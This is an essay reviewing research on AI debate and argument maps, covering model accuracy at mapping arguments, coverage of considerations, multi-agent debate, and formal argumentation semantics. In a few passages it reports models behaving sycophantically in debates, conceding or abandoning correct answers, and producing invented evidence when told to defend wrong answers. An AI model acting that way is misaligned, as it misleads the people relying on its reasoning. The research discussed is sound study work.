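Structuring a discussion takes people effort. Jeuris built a discussion site with only three ideas to learn: statements, support and opposition. In a six-week trial, 18 users posted 128 statements. Most learned to contribute well with little guidance, but the task remained complex. Bhatia and colleagues designed a system to reduce this effort, but have not yet evaluated it. People write ordinary prose while one AI agent draws the structure beside it and another asks about gaps. AI debaters don't get tired of filling in forms, so the effort involved is a weaker objection to having them use structure.

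### How accurately models can do it

Mapping every debate by hand is impractical, so language models would do most of the work. They are now fairly good at finding claims but less reliable at linking them. Their measured accuracy depends heavily on how researchers define a correct map.

Pirozelli and colleagues built a pipeline much like the procedure above. It finds the statements, merges and rewrites them, picks out the main conclusion, and then identifies which statements support or attack each one. They ran it with GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. On 42 short arguments from a textbook, it found the main conclusion 92.5% of the time and about 73% of the statements in the textbook's own diagrams. In the arguments where it found at least two of the textbook's statements, it got about 81% of the links right. Many of the misses came from merging two sentences that the textbook kept separate,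 which is often a matter of taste.

The same system did very badly on standard test sets, which count a statement as found only if its boundaries match the answer exactly. On student essays, its F1 score for links was 0.3 out of 100. (F1 combines the share of real links that a system finds with the share of its reported links that are real.) The score rose to 23 when the researchers supplied the correct statements, still far below the 55 of an older, specially trained system that had to find the statements itself. On medical abstracts, which are shorter, the new system scored 46 with the statements supplied, and the older one scored 39. Exact matching explains the score near zero, but not the weak result on essays with the statements supplied. Length probably contributes to that, and debate transcripts can be long. The maps also differed considerably when the researchers ran the system again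 on the same text.

The test whose material most resembles a debate transcript comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who used speeches from the European Parliament. They took 481 pairs of statements and asked whether one supported the other, attacked it or did neither. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, gave the same answer as the human coders for 74% of the pairs. The coders, experts in EU politics, agreed with one another 76.6% of the time. A model can hardly do much better than that, because some of its "errors" are cases where the experts also disagree. Hahn and colleagues conclude more generally that a moderately complex argument typically has no unique underlying structure, and they would judge a map by whether it is adequate for its purpose. If they are right, letting the debaters contest the map is a way of testing it.

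Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason to prefer even an imperfect map to an ordinary summary. They had two models summarise debates in prose, then compared the balance of arguments in each summary with the balance in the original. Contested proposals often looked popular in the summaries. For example, a proposal to continue a programme of better regulation had a support score of 0.47 in the original debate, where 0.5 means an even balance. Claude Haiku's summary kept three supporting points and one objection, and scored 0.89. Claude Sonnet's summary kept six objections and scored 0.54. The exact numbers deserve little trust, because they come from maps that Haiku drew and Haiku classified only 68% of the test pairs correctly, but readers can see from the text that objections are missing.

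*ReasoningFlow* (2026) reports higher scores, but from an easier test. When a model mapped the written reasoning of other AI systems, its F1 scores were 0.91 for classifying nodes and 0.87 for links. One person checked 30 of these maps by correcting the model's version. A checker who starts from a finished map will probably accept choices they would not have made themselves, and the paper acknowledges that agreement would likely be lower with maps drawn from scratch.

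Models also tend to find too many claims. In *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (2026), three models voting together identified claims in scientific papers with an F1 of 0.86, but every model marked more claims per sentence than the human annotators did. This makes merging duplicates more important. If a map lists "decades ahead", "more life" and "another fifty years" as three nodes, the case for the younger patient looks three times as long as it is.

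Attacks cause particular trouble. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, asked a model to review 112 small maps that human annotators had drawn. It wrongly objected to 11 of them and gave a different verdict on about 6% when shown the same map again. It objected more often when a map contained an undercut, an exception that blocks an inference, and in some cases it read the undercut as support. The model caught at least 96% of each kind of fault that the researchers had planted, such as a missing field or a circle of supporting statements, but an ordinary program catches all of these in about a millisecond, with no false alarms. It makes sense to check the map's form with a program and to use models and people for what the program can't judge, such as whether D really attacks A.

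Debate itself might help with the doubtful links. In *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026), models argued over how two statements in an essay were related. Debating only the links that the first model was unsure about gave the best results of any method without special training, but debating every link gave worse results than one of the simpler methods.

A map can also be well formed and wrong. In *GRAPHIONALE*, a study of whether argument maps help people decide, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 produce 180 maps explaining answers to puzzles. After the researchers refined their instructions, only five maps had structural faults, all of them excess arrows. But the researchers had asked for 60 of the maps to defend a wrong answer, and of these, 26 contained false or invented evidence and 30 drew a wrong conclusion from good evidence. The model was writing its own arguments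 rather than extracting someone else's, so the study is weak evidence of how accurate maps made from transcripts would be. It does show that good structure isn't a sign of a sound argument, and a debater with a weak case may still produce a well-structured map.

None of these experiments mapped a debate between AI systems on a value question. Based on results from related tasks, I would trust a current model to draft the map of the intensive-care debate, but I would want someone to check every arrow.

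### The size of a real map

Four nodes are enough to explain the method, but mapping a public controversy takes many more. The Society Library, a nonprofit run by Jamie Joyce, mapped the dispute over Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear power plant. According to Joyce's *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work*, the map contains 5,862 arguments, claims and pieces of evidence from over 5,000 references, including safety hearings, economic studies and activists' TikTok videos. The work took about 8,000 hours, or nearly an hour and a half per item, and was still unfinished when the grant ran out. The map is too big to fit on one screen.

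Smaller teams have had to map less. Hahn and colleagues wanted to map three decades of research on whether people understand "40 out of 100" better than "40%", but they had the resources to cover only four papers.

Language models change how much work it takes to make a map. Joyce says the Society Library now uses AI to build maps ten times the size of the Diablo Canyon one, but gives no figures for their accuracy. If each of 5,862 items had a single link and a model got one link in ten wrong, the map would contain nearly 600 wrong links. Checking all 5,862 links at five minutes each would take a person about 490 hours, which is much less than 8,000 hours but still about three months of full-time work.

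### What the arrows leave out

Joyce was replying to the blogger Scott Alexander, who argues in *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026) that maps of this kind are doomed. People often ask Alexander for grants to build them, and he always turns them down.

Alexander's main example is the claim that COVID lockdowns hurt the economy. Even if that is true, we can't conclude that lockdowns were bad without knowing how large the damage was, how large the benefits were, and how to compare the two. And a person who thinks lockdowns violate civil rights may not care about the comparison. A circle reading "lockdowns hurt the economy" with an arrow to "lockdowns are bad" leaves all of this out. He thinks adding more circles helps a little, but eventually the user has to work against the format. He also thinks real disagreements rarely result from a factual error or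 a fallacy. On a panel about the risks of AI, he found that people differed mostly in how much weight they gave to theoretical arguments.

Joyce answers, in a reply she had Claude rewrite in Alexander's style, that a map is meant to capture the cascade of further questions. Each question becomes a node with its own evidence and objections. The Society Library uses more than 20 kinds of link, including "qualifies" and "makes less probable", so its maps can show more than "this, therefore that". Joyce says maps are for people who have to understand an argument, such as a council member who must vote tomorrow, rather than for the people having it. She grants that maps do not remove differences in how people frame a question, and that real disputes often depend on how to weigh different kinds of evidence.

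Alexander's objection conflates how many more years the younger patient would gain with whether that gain justifies choosing by age. The intensive-care example separates the two. The number of years is a magnitude, and magnitudes are facts, so the mapper can write "about 35 more years" in node A. The mapper should include the number because a reader may think that 35 years justify choosing by age but two years do not. Alexander is right that many maps omit such numbers, but the format doesn't require the omission. Joyce's reply succeeds on this point.

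How much a year of life matters compared with equal treatment is a weight that no amount of evidence can determine, and adding a twenty-first kind of link wouldn't help. Alexander is right that the arrows don't get a reader to a conclusion here. That would be a serious fault in a map meant to settle the argument, but it matters much less if readers are meant to draw their own conclusions. They still need to see where they have to supply a weight, so the mapper could add a question next to A and C: "How many extra years, if any, would justify choosing by age?"

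Goodwin (2000) argues that Wigmore's charts, an older form of argument map, represented how well an argument meets objections, which is a partial measure of its strength. By that standard, A is weak in the hospital debate, because D attacks it and the first debater has not answered. A reader can see this without any numbers. But an argument can survive every objection and still concern something the reader thinks trivial, so this measure doesn't replace a weight. Kialo lets users rate a claim's impact on a five-point scale. On a value question, averaging those ratings would blend the rankings of people who disagree and present the result as a property of the claim, which comes close to giving a verdict.

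Joyce's case is weakest on the size of the maps. Her council member cannot read 5,862 items by tomorrow, and she says the Society Library turns its maps into reports and decision models for such people. Someone then has to choose what goes into the report, and the European Parliament summaries show how easily objections get left out at that stage. She lists universities, AI companies and a senator among those who have shown interest or asked for help, but offers no evidence that any of them made better decisions as a result.

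Software can ease this problem by showing one node at a time with its immediate neighbours, as Kialo does. One person Wang and colleagues consulted on their design wanted three or four layers with three to five nodes in each, so at most 20 nodes. The opening screen of a large map could be about that size, with the other nodes hidden until the reader opens them. Readers would still depend on someone's choice of what to show first, but they could open any node to find objections missing from the opening screen.

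## Does a debate find considerations that a single model would miss?

A mapper can only record considerations that somebody has raised. Debate is one way to raise them, but the hospital could instead ask a single model for the best reasons for and against giving the bed to the younger patient, and pass that list to the mapper. A debate takes more time and computation, so it is worth running only if it produces more considerations than the list or better evidence of which ones survive criticism.

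### How much one answer covers

Researchers call the aim of such a list Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of opinions that people treat as legitimate in public discussion. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) defines a response as Overton-pluralistic if it contains every reasonable answer to the question. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a large part of the population would agree with it. In the hospital bed example, a response might have to include "choose the younger patient", "ignore age" and "draw lots".

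There is some reason to expect a single model to be good at finding considerations. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* examined why models give less varied answers after being trained as assistants. Much of the apparent loss of variety came from the trained models dropping irrelevant material and writing longer answers that each combined points the untrained model had spread over several attempts.

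However, later benchmarks found large gaps. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,208 people in the United States and used 60 questions about values and politics. Each person wrote their view on three of the questions, rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' answers represented it, and voted on other people's statements. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint. A model covered a viewpoint if the group's average rating of its answer was at least 4. On gun control, an answer that satisfied only the people who wanted stricter laws and a small group in the middle would cover two of six viewpoints and score 0.33, although those two groups made up about two-thirds of the participants.

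The eight models' average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the models covered it raised the score to 0.687. Combining their answers therefore added a great deal of coverage, even though no model had read the others' answers.

These scores may understate what a good list can do. Someone who reads six views and holds only one of them might say that the response as a whole does not represent them. For this reason, *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) changed the question to whether the response contains at least one clear perspective that matches the person's view. The scores also count viewpoints, not the considerations behind them. Six viewpoints on gun control could rest on dozens of considerations, so a list might mention all six and still leave out most of the reasons.

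A model's list of considerations can also depend on what the user says they believe. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, split people's replies to real questions into separate claims and checked how many a model's answer covered. Coverage fell when the user revealed their beliefs. An administrator who asks "Surely we shouldn't choose by age?" may therefore get a narrower list than one who asks neutrally. Assigning sides in a debate gives some protection, because one debater has to argue against whatever the administrator believes.

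### What an opponent could add

The case for debate rests mainly on incentives. A model listing reasons can stop when the list looks complete, but a debater gains by finding anything that damages the other side's case, including facts the other side has reason to omit. For example, the first debater had no incentive to mention the younger patient's heart disease. A model writing a general list might have missed it too, because it answers one claim about one patient and isn't a standard reason for or against choosing by age.

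Debate also shows how the points relate to one another. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) criticises Overton pluralism for treating plurality as "a problem of listing", which leaves out the relationships between views. Someone working from two lists has to guess which items conflict, whereas each reply in a debate responds to a specific point.

But some of the incentives in a debate discourage coverage. Unless developers reward coverage directly, a debater does best by concentrating on its strongest points. Neither debater has a reason to mention a consideration that hurts both sides. Carro and colleagues also found that models argue more persuasively for positions they already hold, so the debater assigned to an unpopular answer may be a weak opponent.

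### What models leave out

The best evidence on what a single model misses comes from *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026). It uses 195 debates, with 1,039 human essays, from Room for Debate, a former *New York Times* feature in which several invited writers answered the same question in short essays. The researchers put the same questions to five models from different companies, then compared the main arguments within groups of up to five essays. Among the human writers, 65.3% of main arguments had no close match in the group, compared with 3.4% among the models.

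One debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models argued that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers said much the same. Others wrote about the advertising campaigns that keep the obsession going, what cleanliness means in different cultures, and the religious purpose of purification rituals.

Models did better when asked for variety. Each model wrote as many essays as there were human writers, all at once, with instructions to make them as different as possible. A typical model recovered 50–55% of the distinct human main arguments, and the five models together recovered 73.9%. Together they found 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8% of those that one person had made.

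Of all the experiments so far, this one comes closest to testing how well a single model does without a debate, and one model missed nearly half of what a handful of people thought of. However, Kim and colleagues measured variety, not quality, and an argument that only one writer made may be a poor one. The models also produced arguments that none of the human writers had made, between 40% and 52% of the total, depending on the model. Some of those may deserve a place on a map.

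Another part of the study bears on whether assigning sides would help. The researchers gave a model one writer's main argument, tone and a short biography, and asked it to write from that person's perspective. When the same model wrote for several people who shared a main argument, only 18.4% of its supporting points were unique, compared with 41.0% for the people themselves. The human writers tended to name specific cases, such as the failure to prepare for Hurricane Sandy, while the models tended to make general statements about what research indicates. A model given someone's position may still lack that person's knowledge. None of these models had an opponent, though, so the study doesn't show what they would have added in reply to one.

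Kim and colleagues also tested six automatic evaluators, and all of them tended to favor essays with common arguments over essays with unique ones. A debater trained on such an evaluator's judgments would learn to leave out the considerations that models already tend to miss.

### Whether later turns break new ground

If debate adds considerations, they should appear as the debaters respond to each other. *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* looked for this in eight-turn debates between four models on 71 motions from the world university championships. A program extracted up to four arguments from each turn and matched each one to the most similar earlier argument in the same debate. To measure similarity, it converted each argument into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists. Similarity rose as the debates went on, partly because later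 arguments had more earlier ones to resemble.

The score is also a poor guide to whether a particular argument is new. Its ranking of 200 pairs of arguments had a correlation of only 0.195 with people's judgements of how repetitive they were. One reason is that a rebuttal often covers the same content as the claim it attacks. "She would not gain more years" closely resembles "she would gain more years". The most similar pairs in the study included both restatements and rebuttals, but only a rebuttal adds a node and an arrow to a map.

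Debaters have material they don't use unless asked. Telling each speaker to introduce at least one new argument, example, causal mechanism, affected group or tradeoff reduced similarity in all six languages tested, by 0.015 to 0.025 on the study's main measure (where 1 means identical in meaning). The change is small, but the instruction is easy to add, so there is little reason to leave it out of a debate meant to map considerations.

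*Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared AI debates with human ones by counting the values they appealed to. The researchers took 60 Chinese competitive debates, each on a different topic, and had five AI systems debate the same topics. A language model scored every supporting point against the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include security, tradition, achievement and universalism (equality, justice and the welfare of everyone). A value counted as present if it made up at least 5% of a debate's total. The human debates averaged 4.9 values and the AI debates between 5.4 and 5.6.

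Within each speech, the AI systems divided their appeals more evenly among these values than the human speakers did. The researchers measured this by entropy, which is zero when a speech appeals to a single value and grows as the appeals spread more evenly across several. Entropy averaged 1.25 for human speeches and between 1.47 and 1.55 for the AI systems. With natural logarithms, those figures correspond to an even division among about 3.5 values for people and 4.3 to 4.7 for AI. On the motion "Love is a necessity for humanity", the human speakers concentrated on care for others and universal welfare. One AI system also brought in pleasure, conformity, achievement, security, autonomy and novelty.

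The researchers then asked 120 members of university debate teams to judge the debates without knowing who had produced them. The judges rated the values in GPT-5.4's debates as slightly clearer than those in the human debates (6.01 against 5.77 on a seven-point scale). But they rated the human debates as the most focused, and when a direct comparison on focus included a human debate, they chose it 74% of the time.

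A lack of focus matters little when making a map, because the mapper separates the claims anyway. The bigger problem is that ten values are too few to measure coverage. In the hospital debate, "a fair share of life" and "equal treatment" would both count as universalism, although they conflict. A debate could cover all ten values and still omit many important considerations.

### Debaters who agree too easily

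An opponent is only useful if it keeps opposing. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had groups of two or three models discuss 50 opinion questions from international surveys. Before each turn, a model received a friendly instruction to seek common ground, a hostile one to stress-test every position and not agree without a substantive reason, or no instruction about tone. Each model labelled how far it agreed with the message it was answering. The ranges cover six combinations of models and group sizes:

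| Instruction | Replies in strong agreement |
|---|---|
| Friendly | 70.7–96.3% |
| None | 64.7–92.4% |
| Hostile | 9.5–19.3% |

Models that are not told to disagree thus mostly endorse one another, so someone mapping considerations would get few objections from them. Hostile instructions changed what the models wrote, but the models kept their original answer over a whole debate in more than 92% of cases.

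That stubbornness is a problem for people who use debate to improve an answer, but a debate can add considerations to a map without changing anyone's mind. In one exchange, two models both completely disagreed with the statement that a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. Under the hostile instruction, one of them still attacked two of the other's reasons, that university suits everyone and that it is a fundamental right. The other model accepted both objections and rewrote its reasons but kept its answer. A mapper could use both objections, and neither would show up in a count of changed answers.

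In a further test, Qian privately told one model to oppose the central conclusion of the message it was answering. All 300 of its replies then disagreed. Debaters in AI debate are similarly assigned sides, so this suggests that assigning sides is enough to keep the argument going, though it doesn't ensure that the objections are new. Qian suspects that models with the same information have little to tell each other, and recommends giving them different information or tools. In the hospital debate, one side could search research on survival and the other legal cases about age discrimination. Nobody has tested yet whether that would help.

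Debaters that are free to change sides can give in too soon. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, using two older models and questions with known answers. When two copies of Llama 3.3 70B discussed common-sense questions without a judge, they failed to settle on the right answer in 86% of the cases where only one of them had started with it. Debaters that abandoned correct answers more often also scored higher for sycophancy, here meaning that they echoed the others instead of reasoning independently (the correlation was 0.90). The most accurate groups tended to combine an agreeable debater with a more independent one, and they usually did better than groups in which every debater was as stubborn as possible.

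A debater with an assigned side cannot abandon its answer in this way, but it can still concede a point too readily. The resulting error in a map is easy to overlook, because a mapper would record the concession as something both sides accept. If the second debater had conceded that "he's had his turn" without arguing against it, the map would have shown the most contested idea in the debate as a point of agreement.

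### Measuring coverage without a full list

A map's coverage is the share of the relevant considerations it contains, and on a value question nobody knows how many there are in total. There are at least three ways to estimate coverage, and each can give misleading results.

An evaluator can compare the map with one made by experts or a large group of people. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends two measures. Coverage is the number of matching items divided by the number on the human list. Validity is the number of matching items divided by the number the model produced. If experts list 20 considerations about the hospital bed and an AI map has 25, of which 15 match, its coverage is 75% and its validity is 60%. Without the second measure, a model could raise its score by listing as many items as possible, whether or not they were relevant.

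The ten unmatched items may be irrelevant, or they may be considerations that the experts missed, so someone has to read them before counting them as errors. The score also depends on who made the human list. If the experts were all doctors, a map could score 100% and still leave out what patients' families care about. The evaluator also has to merge duplicates before counting items. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark built from Kialo's maps and Reddit comments, found that models overestimate the number of distinct viewpoints in a text, which would make a map look fuller than it is.

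A second approach needs no human list. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, then counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. An evaluator can apply the same method to two independent debates. If the first produces 20 considerations, the second produces 18, and 12 appear in both, the estimated total is 20 × 18 / 12 = 30. The two debates produced 26 different considerations between them, so about four are missing.

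The calculation assumes that every consideration is equally easy to find and that the debates are independent, and neither is true of debates between models. In the cleanliness example, any two of the five models would have overlapped completely, and the formula would have estimated that there was only one main argument. Estimates based on runs of similar models are therefore too low, which makes coverage look better than it is. Runs with different models, different sources of information, or human debaters would give a more realistic estimate.

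The third approach is to count how many new nodes each round adds and stop when the number falls close to zero. This helps decide when a debate is no longer worth continuing, but it shows only that these debaters have run out of ideas. The figures from Kim and colleagues can be read as measuring the same thing. The fifth human writer in a group had about a 65% chance of making a main argument that the other four had not made, while a fifth model had about a 3% chance. Someone who saw only the models' arguments would have wrongly concluded that there were no more to find.

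### The comparison that is missing

The claim that a debate finds more considerations than a single balanced answer is plausible but untested. No published study appears to have counted the considerations each produces on the same value questions.

Results from other kinds of task are not encouraging. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) found that ordinary debate produced less varied ideas than independent attempts followed by a vote, even when every debater was a different model. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small models on tasks with known answers. Debate beat a single attempt by three to seven percentage points where there was room to improve. But it only matched or did worse than taking the most common answer from as many independent attempts as the debate had used, and it processed 3.4 times as much text. In both studies the debaters were trying to produce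 a good answer together, so the results may not carry over to opponents who each defend a side. They do show that a single list is too easy a baseline, so eight turns of debate should be compared with eight separate lists merged into one.

A fair experiment would give both methods the same models, information and budget. People who don't know which method produced which map would merge the duplicates and decide which considerations are relevant. They should count attacks separately from new reasons, because the two methods may have different strengths. Independent lists from several models recover many of the common reasons. They are least likely to contain a reply like the one about heart disease, which only makes sense after someone has claimed that the younger patient would gain more years.

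Until someone runs that experiment, a hospital could combine the two methods by asking several models for lists, merging them, and giving the result to both debaters before they start. The debaters could then spend their turns attacking the listed reasons and adding new ones. Every node they added to the map would be a consideration that the merged list had missed.

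## What can a map conclude without naming a winner?

Some conclusions follow from the arrows on a finished map, whatever the reader thinks of the values involved. On the intensive-care map, two nodes support choosing the younger patient for her age: A, that she would gain more years of life, and B, that the older patient has already had most of a normal lifespan. C, that both have an equal claim to the bed, opposes this choice, and B and C attack each other. D, that the younger patient's other illness leaves both with about the same expected years, attacks A. A reader can see what follows from the links on a map this small. Nobody could do that with hundreds of nodes, but argumentation theorists have worked out procedures that a computer can follow.

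### What every consistent reader accepts

In *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, Dung (1995) set out to explain the old saying that the one who has the last word laughs best. In his example, two people whose countries are at war argue about who is blocking peace talks. The first complains that the second's government does not recognise his. She replies that his government doesn't recognise hers either, so neither can claim victory. He then calls hers a terrorist government, which would justify his government's refusal to recognise it. If the exchange stops there, he has won the point.

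Dung defines an argumentation framework as a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. It leaves out the arguments' content and any support between them. A set of arguments defends an argument if it attacks everything that attacks that argument. Dung calls a set complete if its members do not attack one another and it contains exactly the arguments it defends.

The smallest complete set is the grounded extension. You can find it on a finite map by starting with the arguments that nothing attacks, adding every argument they defend, and repeating until there is nothing left to add. On the hospital map, only D has no attacker. D doesn't defend B or C, because it attacks neither, and nothing can defend A, because D attacks A and nothing attacks D. The grounded extension therefore contains only D. Theorists label D "in", A "out" because an accepted argument attacks it, and B and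 C "undecided".

The hospital map has three complete sets. A reader who stays neutral between B and C accepts D alone, and a reader who takes a side accepts D with either B or C. Dung proved that every complete set contains the grounded extension, which here is just D, so every consistent reader who accepts whatever they can defend accepts D. Consistency alone would not guarantee this, because a reader who accepts nothing is also consistent.

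The grounded extension can also leave out claims that both sides accept. Suppose B and C both attacked a new claim, E, and E attacked another claim, F. Readers who side with either B or C would reject E and accept F, but the grounded extension would leave F undecided because it contains neither B nor C. A mapper who wants to find all the agreement should also check which claims readers on each side would accept.

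D is "in" because the debater arguing for the younger patient never answered it, which does not make it true. If that debater produced a cardiologist's report that treatment would restore the patient's life expectancy, the report would attack D, and D would be out and A in again. A debate that stops at an arbitrary point therefore favors whoever spoke last, much like the advantage Carro and colleagues found with an AI judge. The debate should continue until neither side has a new objection, and the map should mark any node that the other side had no chance to answer.

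### Letting readers rank the values

Labeling a question "undecided" does not show readers how they could decide it. Bench-Capon's *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* gives the example of two people arguing about income tax. One wants to raise it to promote equality, and the other opposes the increase because they think enterprise deserves its reward. Each can accept that the other has a point and still disagree, because they rank equality and enterprise differently.

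Bench-Capon therefore attaches a value to each argument and distinguishes an attack from a defeat. An audience is a reader or group described by how it ranks the values at stake. An attack defeats its target unless the audience ranks the target's value above the attacker's. Factual claims have no value attached, and he lets them defeat any argument they attack, whatever the audience's ranking. The rest of the calculation follows Dung, with defeats in place of attacks.

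The hospital map involves three values, which readers can rank in six ways. Only one comparison affects the result:

| Node | Readers who put a fair share of life above equal treatment | Readers who put equal treatment above a fair share of life |
|---|---|---|
| A | Reject | Reject |
| B | Accept | Reject |
| C | Reject | Accept |
| D | Accept | Accept |

Each column covers three of the six rankings, because it makes no difference where "saving the most life" ranks. Even readers who put that value first have to give up A, since D is a factual claim. They can keep their ranking, but on these facts it gives them no reason to prefer the younger patient. Similarly, a reader in the left-hand column can reject C because B outweighs it in this case, and still think that equal treatment matters.

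Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if it holds for every ranking of the values, subjectively acceptable if it holds for at least one but not all, and indefensible if it holds for none. D is objectively acceptable, B and C are subjectively acceptable, and A is indefensible. If a reader has no preference between a fair share of life and equal treatment, both attacks succeed, and B and C stay undecided as in Dung's framework. *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* (2011) also allows for audiences that rank only some of the values.

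These results depend on the value tags. If the mapper had tagged both B and C "equality", no ranking could have separated them. Bench-Capon describes such a loop as a dilemma in which people have no rational grounds for choosing. If the mapper had tagged D with its own value, such as "caution", readers who ranked saving life above caution could have kept A without disputing the medical facts.

### When different values lead to the same answer

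People can rank values differently and still have to accept the same conclusion. Bench-Capon shows this with a case from legal philosophy. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own. To avoid a coma, he enters the house of Carla, another diabetic, while she is out and uses some of hers. Does he have to replace it?

The map has six arguments, four based on life and two on property. Hal's defence is that a person may use someone else's property to save their own life. The objection that he has also endangered Carla, who may need the insulin when she gets home, is based on life too, so it defeats his defence even for readers who put life above property. For readers who put property first, the demand that he replace the insulin defeats the defence directly.

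Hal can also plead that nobody should die because they are too poor to pay. The principle that nobody may save their own life by endangering someone else's defeats this plea. Only Hal's original defence attacks that principle, and it has already failed under both rankings. Once the plea of poverty fails, nothing defeats the demand for replacement, so everyone has to accept it, including people who think life matters more than property.

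If Carla were a pharmacist without diabetes, Hal would not be endangering her. Readers who put life first could then accept both his defence and his plea of poverty, while those who put property first would still demand replacement. Whether Carla has diabetes therefore determines whether everyone must accept the demand or only some readers. Bench-Capon adds that another diabetic might rely on Carla's supply. Someone could answer that she has plenty in stock, but Hal had no way of knowing that. With these arguments on the map, everyone must accept the demand again. Adding a missing consideration can change the status of arguments already on a map, so poor coverage affects the map's conclusions as well as its list of reasons.

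A map that names no winner should still show when every reason on one side is indefensible. On the hospital map, however, the answer "yes" still has some support. Of the reasons so far, only a fair share of life (B) favours choosing the younger patient for her age, and only for readers who rank it above equal treatment.

This three-way sorting suits a value question. Everyone can accept the objectively acceptable arguments and drop the indefensible ones. The subjectively acceptable ones show where the answer depends on what people care about. A hospital committee could remove A from its draft rule without a vote and spend its meeting weighing a fair share of life against equal treatment. If the committee had only a verdict of "no", it would not know that A had failed or that B had not.

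A similar sorting works for one person who is still deciding. In *A formal framework for deliberated judgment* (2018), a proposition is justifiable if a decisive argument supports it, untenable if a decisive argument trumps each argument in its favour, and otherwise neither. Suppose D is decisive and no further arguments turn up. Then "choose the younger patient" is neither justifiable nor untenable, because D trumps A, but the only argument against B is C, which also faces an objection. The answer "no" is neither as well, since it rests on C. The framework is meant to capture part of the idea of reflective equilibrium by identifying which opinions would survive further arguments.

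Rankings have their own limits. *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) explains that in the standard version, each argument appeals to only one value, although a real argument may appeal to several. A ranking also ignores amounts. A reader might choose by age when the patients are forty years apart but not when the gap is four years, and no single ranking of the two values describes that reader. So a reader has to rank the values for the particular case on the map, and a committee writing a general rule would need to sort the arguments again for several age gaps.

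Ten values can be ranked in more than 3.6 million ways, too many for a map to have a column for each. The mapper could instead note beside B and C which comparison they depend on.

### A system that reports disagreement

*Rashomon Memory* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) presents a prototype memory system for an AI agent that helps a team deal with a client. The system uses the grounded extension to decide when not to recommend anything. Three separately instructed language models record the same events, one focusing on the relationship, one on risk and one on finance. When the user asks a question, each model proposes an interpretation and may attack the others' as misleading. If the grounded extension contains one interpretation, the system presents it. If it contains several, the system combines them. If it is empty, the system reports the disagreement.

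The system chose no winner for one of four test questions, about how to prepare for a quarterly review with the client. Each model attacked the recommendations of the other two, and none of the recommendations survived. The system listed all three, to repair the partnership, fix compliance problems or recover lost profit, and explained that it could not choose without knowing the team's priority.

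The rule works here because every node is a complete answer to the user's question. On the hospital map, D would make the grounded extension non-empty even though the main question remains open. For a map of considerations, the better test is whether the surviving reasons for each answer are undecided.

The models generate the attacks, so the result is only as good as their criticism. When the user asked whether an earlier discount had been a good decision, the models generated no attacks, and the system combined their assessments. Yet the answer could easily depend on the team's priorities. A lack of attacks may mean that the views are compatible, or that no model checked for conflicts. Sadowski and Chudziak do not claim that the system improves decisions, and they have not tested it with users.

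### How scores bring the winner back

Sorting arguments into three groups is coarse. In *Evaluating dialectical structures with bayesian methods*, Betz observes that some claims in a debate are better justified than others, which labels like "defeated" and "undefeated" cannot show. Graded semantics is a family of methods that give each argument a number instead. Each argument starts with a strength, often between 0 and 1. Supporting arguments raise this number and attacking arguments lower it, with stronger arguments having more effect.

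One widely used method is Quantitative Argumentation Debate, or QuAD. Its rules, for an argument with starting strength w, are:

- **If it has only attackers:** multiply w by (1 − strength) for each attacker.
- **If it has only supporters:** multiply (1 − w) by (1 − strength) for each supporter, then subtract the result from 1.
- **If it has both:** work out both numbers and take their average.

If every argument starts at 0.5, one supporter alone raises a claim to 0.75 and one attacker alone lowers it to 0.25. A claim with one of each stays at 0.5, the average of the two. If the mapper then splits the supporting reason into two nodes, the value from support alone rises to 0.875 and the average rises to 0.5625, so the claim gains strength although nobody has thought of a new reason.

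QuAD is defined only for maps without loops, so it cannot score the hospital map until someone deletes one of the arrows between B and C. Suppose every node starts at 0.5 and C counts as an attack on the answer "yes". Then "yes" scores 0.48 if the mapper keeps C's attack on B, and 0.59 if the mapper keeps B's attack on C. A choice made to suit the software would determine whether the answer scores above or below 0.5, and many readers would take that for the result of the debate.

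The starting strengths raise the same problem. *Have You Been Convinced?* (2026), which applies graded methods to online discussions, describes the choice of starting strengths as critical but underexplored. The system in *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) estimates them from the text, then updates them using the links between arguments. Its tests used ten short debates of about ten arguments each. A factual claim's starting strength could reflect the quality of the evidence, but the strength of "each patient has an equal claim" would have to reflect how much somebody thinks equality matters. Giving every node 0.5 does not avoid this, because it treats all the values as equally important.

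Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, tested whether language models rank arguments the way QuAD does. They used 19 small online debates and the three acts of the jury play *Twelve Angry Men*, all already mapped by researchers. They removed the arrows from the maps, gave the arguments in their original order to four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, and compared the models' rankings of argument strength with QuAD's. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings had the same order, and 0 would mean they had no relationship.

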